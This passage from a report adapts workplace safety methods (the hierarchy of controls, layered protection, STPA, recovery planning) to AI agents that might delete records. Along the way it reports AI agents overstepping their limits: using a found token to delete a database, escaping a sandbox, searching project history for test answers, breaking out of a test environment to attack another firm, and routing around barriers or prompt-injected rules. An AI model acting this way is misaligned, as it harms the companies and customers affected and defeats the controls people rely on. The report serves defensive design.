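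HSL (2016), HSE's research laboratory, warns that layer of protection analysis is poorly suited to complex systems in which many failures depend on one another, as they do in many agent systems. A company can still use the method to find shared causes of failure, but it should test the safeguards together on the same dangerous actions before relying on a risk estimate made by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

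### When another safeguard is worth adding

A weak layer is worth adding if it prevents more loss than it costs:

actions now getting through × share the new layer would catch × average loss per action > cost of the new layer

The cost of adding a safeguard layer includes the legitimate work it blocks and the time people spend on it. If 6 harmful actions per 200 tasks get past the existing safeguards and a new layer would catch one in seven of them, it would prevent slightly less than one per 200 tasks. At an average loss of $300 per action, the layer would be worth about $250 per 200 tasks.

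The share in this formula has to be measured on the actions that existing layers miss, because a safeguard's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds. Yang tested a list of 50 banned text patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own but still caught two or three of the 19 to 32 that each group of three judges had failed to stop. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the text patterns' own misses by 20%, yet caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

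A new safeguard can also weaken an existing one. According to the fuel storage guidance, people may take less care when they know someone will check their work. Suppose a checker misses 17% of dangerous actions, and a company adds human approval that catches 13.6% of those that reach it. If the company then relaxes the checker so that it misses 19.7%, the two together miss about 17% (0.197 × 0.864), the same as the original checker alone.

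For serious accidents, British regulators deliberately favour adding safeguards. According to SEPA, where the risk is high but tolerable, a site must adopt a reasonable measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulators propose a cost threshold that rises with the risk, from equal to the benefit at the low end of this risk range to ten times the benefit at the high end. A company could treat irreversible losses caused by agents the same way.

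### A written rule with a narrow permission

A written rule and a permission work well together when each covers something the other does not. Suppose that without safeguards, the customer-support agent would destroy records in 100 of every 10,000 tasks, by deleting them in 80 and overwriting them with blanks in 20. A written rule prevents three quarters of each kind, about the improvement that Sonnet 4.6 showed in OverEager-Bench. A permission blocks every deletion but no overwriting.

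| Safeguard | Deletions | Overwritten records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Written rule | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Permission | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The two safeguards together work better than either alone if the rule reduces harm that the permission still allows. If the rule is only "never delete customer records", the agent might not apply it to overwriting, and the total could stay at 20. The company should write the rule to cover what the permission cannot block. If the permission blocks every way of destroying a record, the rule prevents no further losses, though it may reduce failed commands and attempts to get around the permission.

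A prompt injection could cancel the rule's benefit. The permission would still block deletions, but an attacker could switch to overwriting, so the figure of 20 would no longer hold.

### Why severity matters

In the table, the written rule and the permission leave similar totals, but the losses may not be equally serious. If the database keeps earlier versions of overwritten records but not deleted ones, staff can restore the 20 overwritten records with some effort but can't recover the 20 deleted ones.

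The fuel storage guidance allows for this by setting a lower tolerable frequency for worse outcomes. A noticeable smell outside the site becomes unacceptable at about ten times a year. The limit for a catastrophic release is once in 10,000 years.

A company can use such a limit to choose its next safeguard. Suppose its agent does 1,000 tasks a year, 2.9% of them contain an out-of-scope action that gets through, and one in 1,000 of those actions would delete the production database. That would happen about once in 34 years. If the company will accept no more than once in 1,000 years, it needs another layer that fails at most 3.4% of the time. The options below use the figures already worked out, some of them invented for illustration:

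| Added layer | Chance that it fails | Expected loss of the database |
|---|---|---|
| A second, similar checker | About 50% | Once in about 70 years |
| A permission tested yearly | 10% | Once in about 340 years |
| A permission tested monthly | 0.8% | Once in about 4,100 years |

Only the permission with monthly tests meets the target.

Severity also changes as companies give agents more access. Anthropic writes that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage that one failure could do keeps growing. If a company halves the rate of failures but connects the agent to twice as much valuable data, its expected loss stays the same. But the worst case is twice as bad, which matters more to a company that could survive many small losses but not one large one. A separate, tested backup could reduce the harm from a deletion from the loss of the business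 to a day of repairs, although it would not make deletions less likely.

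## Where the workplace analogy fails for AI agents

Safety specialists designed the hierarchy of controls for people who work near dangerous machines. AI agents differ from both, and seven of the differences are large enough to test the analogy. Two of them mainly affect how people label safeguards: the agent is both worker and hazard, and it has no counterpart to personal protective equipment (PPE). The other five change what a company should build, test or pay for. These judgments and the workplace comparisons behind them are inferences unless attributed to a named source.

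### The agent is both worker and hazard

In a workplace, safety rules usually protect the person who follows them. A press operator who ignores a warning sign risks losing a hand. When an agent ignores a rule against deleting records, the loss falls on the company and its customers, not on the agent. Wayne noticed this mismatch when applying the hierarchy to software, because the hierarchy's purpose was "to protect people from machines, not machines from people".

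However, many workplace rules protect someone other than the worker who follows them. A colleague who reads the tag on a conveyor's breaker has a rule to follow but is also a danger to the mechanic inside, and a lock still protects the mechanic better than a tag. Du and colleagues similarly treat an agent that runs laboratory instruments as an operator who will sometimes make mistakes.

The levels also keep their meaning if the hazard is a specific thing the agent can do, such as delete a table, rather than the agent as a whole. If the whole agent were the hazard, elimination could only mean getting rid of it. The double role is therefore mostly a problem of terminology.

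A press operator who notices a loose guard has a personal reason to report it. An agent with more access than its job requires has no such reason, and it may use the access, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a powerful token. A company should therefore check for excess access itself rather than rely on the agent to report it.

### Agents that find a way around

The workplace analogy fails because an AI agent can look for ways around a barrier, which a hazard such as a saw blade cannot do. When a barrier blocks an agent, the agent gets an error message, and its next tool call may try another route to the same goal. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic's models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history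 for the answers to a coding test. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company, and OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week.

Workers also get around guards, so the difference is partly one of degree. But an agent can try many ways around a guard in a few minutes, and it does not get bored, or worry that a supervisor will catch it, the way a person might.

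Security engineering might be a better model than occupational safety. In the foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, the security specialist Schneier distinguishes a reliable program, which has to work despite random errors, from a secure one, which has to work against "an intelligent and malicious adversary". An agent that works around a barrier falls between these cases. It usually has no malicious aim, but its errors are not random, because its goal steers it towards gaps that would let it finish the task.

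Security engineering is a better guide than workplace safety to testing a barrier. A filter that blocks 99% of the ways to delete a file may give little protection if the agent keeps trying until it finds one of the remaining 1%. A company should therefore test its barriers with tasks that the agent cannot complete without crossing them, and check what the agent tries. It should also give the agent an acceptable way to stop and report that it is stuck.

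The hierarchy still works for choosing a safeguard, and an agent that searches for gaps strengthens the case for its upper levels. If the machine has no production login, the agent has no gap to find there. Security engineering also focuses on attackers, but many agent failures don't involve one, such as when compaction drops a rule from the agent's context.

### Every copy changes at once

A workforce usually becomes more or less reliable slowly, as people gain experience, get tired or leave. Every copy of an AI model has the same training, so a new version can change, in a single day, how all of a company's agents follow rules. Suppose the agents do 10,000 tasks a day and break a certain rule in 0.1% of them. If a new version raises that rate to 1%, violations rise from about 10 a day to about 100.

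Safeguards may also stop fitting an agent after its model is upgraded. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed how an AI developer that uses a coding agent on its own software could lose control of the agent's changes. They point out that an upgrade changes the agent's behaviour immediately, while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model. An alert threshold that suited the old model might miss the new one's mistakes. They worked from public documents and did not check whether this has happened at any company.

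The uniformity of AI agents also has advantages. A fix reaches every copy, and a company can test a new version far more thoroughly than it could test a new employee. A model that breaks the rule 1% of the time has a 95% chance of breaking it at least once in 300 trial tasks (1 − 0.99^300). A model with the old rate of 0.1% still has about a 26% chance of doing so, so a single violation is a reason to run more trials, not proof that the new version is worse.

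A company should therefore repeat its tests of written rules and automated checks whenever the model changes, and keep using the old version until the new one passes, if the vendor allows that. A database permission does not need to be retested for whether the model complies with it, which is another reason to prefer one, but the new version may still find routes that the permission does not cover.

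### Limits that are cheap to add and easy to edit

Enforced limits are cheaper in software than in a factory, as Wayne argues, but they are also easier to undo. When an administrator lets one more program run outside the sandbox, the change is a line in a settings file, which is harder to notice than a missing guard on a press.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could weaken a company's safeguards over several months. Staff add exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything. Each change may be sensible, but nobody reviews their combined effect.

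Carlucci and colleagues also searched AI developers' published safety frameworks and related public material for the people responsible for such decisions. They could identify who or what enforces several controls, including sandboxing and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the policies behind them. They found someone with authority to expand a model's use but nobody with authority to restrict it. They stress that such people may exist inside the companies without appearing in the documents.

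The best reply is that software also makes limits easy to check. In the earlier example, where an administrator mistakenly restores an agent's delete rights, the protection was missing about 0.8% of the time with monthly tests. An automatic hourly check would reduce this to about 0.001%, plus the time it takes to correct the setting. Inspecting every machine guard that often would cost too much.

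A company should therefore use more enforced limits than a factory would, but also budget for keeping them in place. Each exception needs an owner and an expiry date. The hourly check has to run under an account the agent can't use, or the agent could edit the check as well.

### Limits that only language can express

A permission can stop an agent from posting in a forum, but it can't block only the replies that the user didn't authorize. This was the problem in one of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues built. If the agent's job includes posting, blocking every post keeps it from doing that job, and allowing every post means that only a written rule limits what it posts.

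*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a privacy leak that involves no attacker. A user adds a calendar appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the colleagues involved and mentions the appointment. It needs permission to read the calendar and to send email, so neither permission is excessive.

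The example also shows that software can enforce more of a written rule than one might expect. Doshi and colleagues start from a requirement that notification emails leave out private information unless the user agrees to include it. They restate it in a form that software can check. The restated rule treats an event's details as private from anyone not attending it, and forbids any email from containing data that is private from its recipient. Software outside the agent would enforce this by checking the data's labels before each email goes out.

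They sort such constraints into four groups:

- The software blocks some flows of data outright, such as private details going into an email.
- It requires others. After each change to an event, the agent must email every attendee once.
- It allows safe actions without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- It asks the user about unclear or high-stakes cases, such as whether to explain the reason for a change.

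Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model, a mathematical description of the agent and its tools. A program searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks when the model had no constraints and found none with them, while useful sequences such as rescheduling a meeting remained possible. The test does not yet show that the method works on a real agent. The model also assumes that the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues propose that tool providers supply them, with "unsure" as a permitted label that prompts a question to the user.

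Turning a written rule into an engineering control inevitably leaves some of the rule out. Suppose a support agent may reply only to customers who have asked for help and must not promise anything the company can't deliver. A gateway can check that the customer has an open request and limit the agent to one reply per request. But it cannot reliably recognise a promise, so the company still needs a written rule for that part, perhaps with a second model that checks each draft against it.

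Workplaces have the same difficulty, as the hospital teams found with sepsis, and the hierarchy allows procedures where nothing stronger is practical. The difficulty still matters for design because software can often enforce only part of a rule. A company should split such a rule, enforce the part that software can check, and concentrate its testing and human review on the rest.

### Safeguards that fit no level

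Developers train models to follow instructions and respect the limits of a task. Training acts close to the source of the hazard, which the Office of Technology Assessment considered the mark of a good control, but it does not guarantee that a model will comply. Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective".

The sorting test doesn't help much here, because training shapes a model's response to every sentence, so the model can't ignore its training the way it can ignore a sentence.

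Choosing a better-trained model looks most like substitution, since it replaces a dangerous model with a less dangerous one that does the same job. The gain can be considerable. In AuthorizationBench, out-of-scope rates ranged from 15.4% for one model to 23.7% for another, although GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varied from about 14% in two harnesses to 18.9% in a third.

Calling a better model a "substitution" could do harm if a company took the label literally. Substitution ranks above engineering controls, so the company might conclude that a better model makes a database permission unnecessary. It would be safer to treat training like a written rule and keep the permission.

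Personal protective equipment (PPE) has no clear counterpart for AI agents. Wayne explains that anything placed between a person and a program is itself software, so most candidates are engineering controls. The main exceptions are in security, where password managers and two-step logins protect the people who use them. A company loses nothing by leaving this level empty, since the gap affects only how controls are classified.

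The hierarchy also leaves out backups and other means of recovery, which is a more serious omission. Leaving out recovery makes sense for a hand crushed in a press, which no procedure reliably restores, but a deleted database can often be restored in full.

Occupational safety does have broader schemes. WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Serious incident and fatality prevention model and guidebook* (2026) uses the hierarchy both for controls that prevent exposure and for those that reduce its impact. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* (2017) describes a still broader one, the Haddon Matrix. This is a table with rows for the time before, during and after an injury, and columns for the person, the equipment and the environment. The version below adapts it to an agent that might delete the wrong records.

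| | The agent | Its tools and credentials | The database and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A written rule forbids deleting production records. | The agent's account has no delete permission in production. | Staff keep test and production data on separate servers. |
| During | The agent stops when a count of records is unexpectedly high. | A gateway limits how many records one command can delete. | An alert reaches an administrator who can stop the agent. |
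| After | The agent reports what it deleted. | The administrator revokes the agent's token. | Staff restore the records from a backup. |

A company following the hierarchy would spend most of its effort on the first row. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes prevention controls, which make agent failures less frequent, from recovery controls, which limit the impact of those failures. It recommends more and stronger controls of both kinds when the stakes are high.

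How easily people can undo an action also affects how much freedom an agent can have. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that software classify each action before the agent takes it, according to whether people could restore the previous state exactly, compensate for the action, recover only with difficulty, or not undo it at all. Restoring an earlier version of a file would be an exact restoration, and refunding a mistaken charge would be compensation. PocketOS's work to rebuild bookings from emails and payment records was a difficult recovery. A company could let an agent take exactly reversible actions unsupervised and require approval for irreversible ones.

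The existence of an undo command is not enough to put an action in the first group. According to *Can You Undo It?*, a sound claim that people can restore something has five requirements, given here with examples for a database:

- The earlier state still exists, for instance in last night's backup.
- Whoever has to restore it has the authority to do so.
- Someone has verified that the recovery works.
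- Restoring the old records will not wipe out later work, such as today's orders.
- The action had no irreversible effects elsewhere, such as an email that a customer has already read.

The experiments behind this classification confirmed several of the expected recoveries but also revealed an exception involving Git merges. The researchers do not claim that every label is correct or that the system reduces harm in real use.

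Few agent designs provide for recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That figure includes systems that only reverse a stored fact or a half-finished task. Mechanisms for undoing an outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion, were even rarer. A company should therefore probably build recovery into its database and file store instead of relying on the agent to provide it.

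### Harm from controls that interact

Ranking safeguards one at a time can miss harm that arises from how the parts of a system interact. In Doshi and colleagues' example, reading a calendar and sending email were both legitimate, and the leak came from doing one after the other. Safeguards can also cause failures. Wayne cites a talk by Lorin Hochstein on Netflix outages caused by software meant to protect the system.

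The main rival to the hierarchy for such problems comes from systems theory. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which is possible even if no part has broken. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such cases in advance. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI and describe four steps:

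1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system, such as an agent being connected to the wrong database.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, with what commands and what feedback.
3. Examine each command for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

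The third step uses four standard prompts. For the agent that clears old test records, they might produce the following:

| Problem with the delete command | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when needed. | Test records that contain real customers' details stay in the database for years. |
| The agent gives it when it should not. | The agent deletes production records. |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time. | The agent deletes records before the nightly backup has copied them, and a colleague still needed one. |
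| The agent continues for too long or stops too soon. | The agent finishes with the old records and goes on to delete new ones. |

A company that started from the rule "never delete production data" would probably think only of the second row. The third row is especially easy to miss because nothing is broken. The agent has the right permission and deletes the records it was told to delete, and the backup software works. The remedy is to control the order of events. The hierarchy then helps the company choose how, by ranking a database that refuses deletions until the backup has finished above an instruction to wait.

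STPA can also easily represent the agent's double role. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can be both a controller and something others control. For example, the agent controls the database through its commands, while the developer controls the agent.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA on their coding agent and found that timing was a major weakness. A correct command to shut the agent down may arrive too late because the company's approval procedure is slow or the warning signal is waiting in a queue. They note that public descriptions of such systems mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. For actions that fast, a company needs a barrier or a way to recover, because even a perfectly accurate monitor could not prevent the loss.

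They also applied a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ways ordinary variation in people's work could combine to cause harm. In their model, the same policies shape developers' instructions, the agent's sandbox, code review and monitoring. Pressure to work faster could therefore weaken all four at once, and a mistake that several of them would once have caught might get past them all.

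The reviewer receives the agent's explanation along with its code, so even a careful reviewer may confirm that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. A company could show reviewers the code first, much as Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated checker.

The evidence for these methods is still limited. Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, so their patterns are candidates that developers would need to check. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and dropped two patterns that did not hold up. They acknowledge that other analysts might draw the control structure differently. FRAM is based on the assumption that people and systems do their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to an agent that deliberately evades its controls. Barrett and colleagues add that no hazard analysis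 method, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

STPA identifies what a system must prevent but does not rank the ways to prevent it, so it does not replace the hierarchy. Doshi and colleagues combine the two ideas in a sensible order, although they do not refer to the hierarchy. They first use STPA to find what could go wrong with the calendar agent, and then prefer constraints that software enforces to instructions that the model might not follow.

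The extra analysis is most likely to change a design when several agents, people or safeguards act on the same system. A company whose only agent reads a public price list would gain little from it. If a company's agent can delete records while backups run and employees use the same database, the company should at least go through the four prompts for every destructive command.
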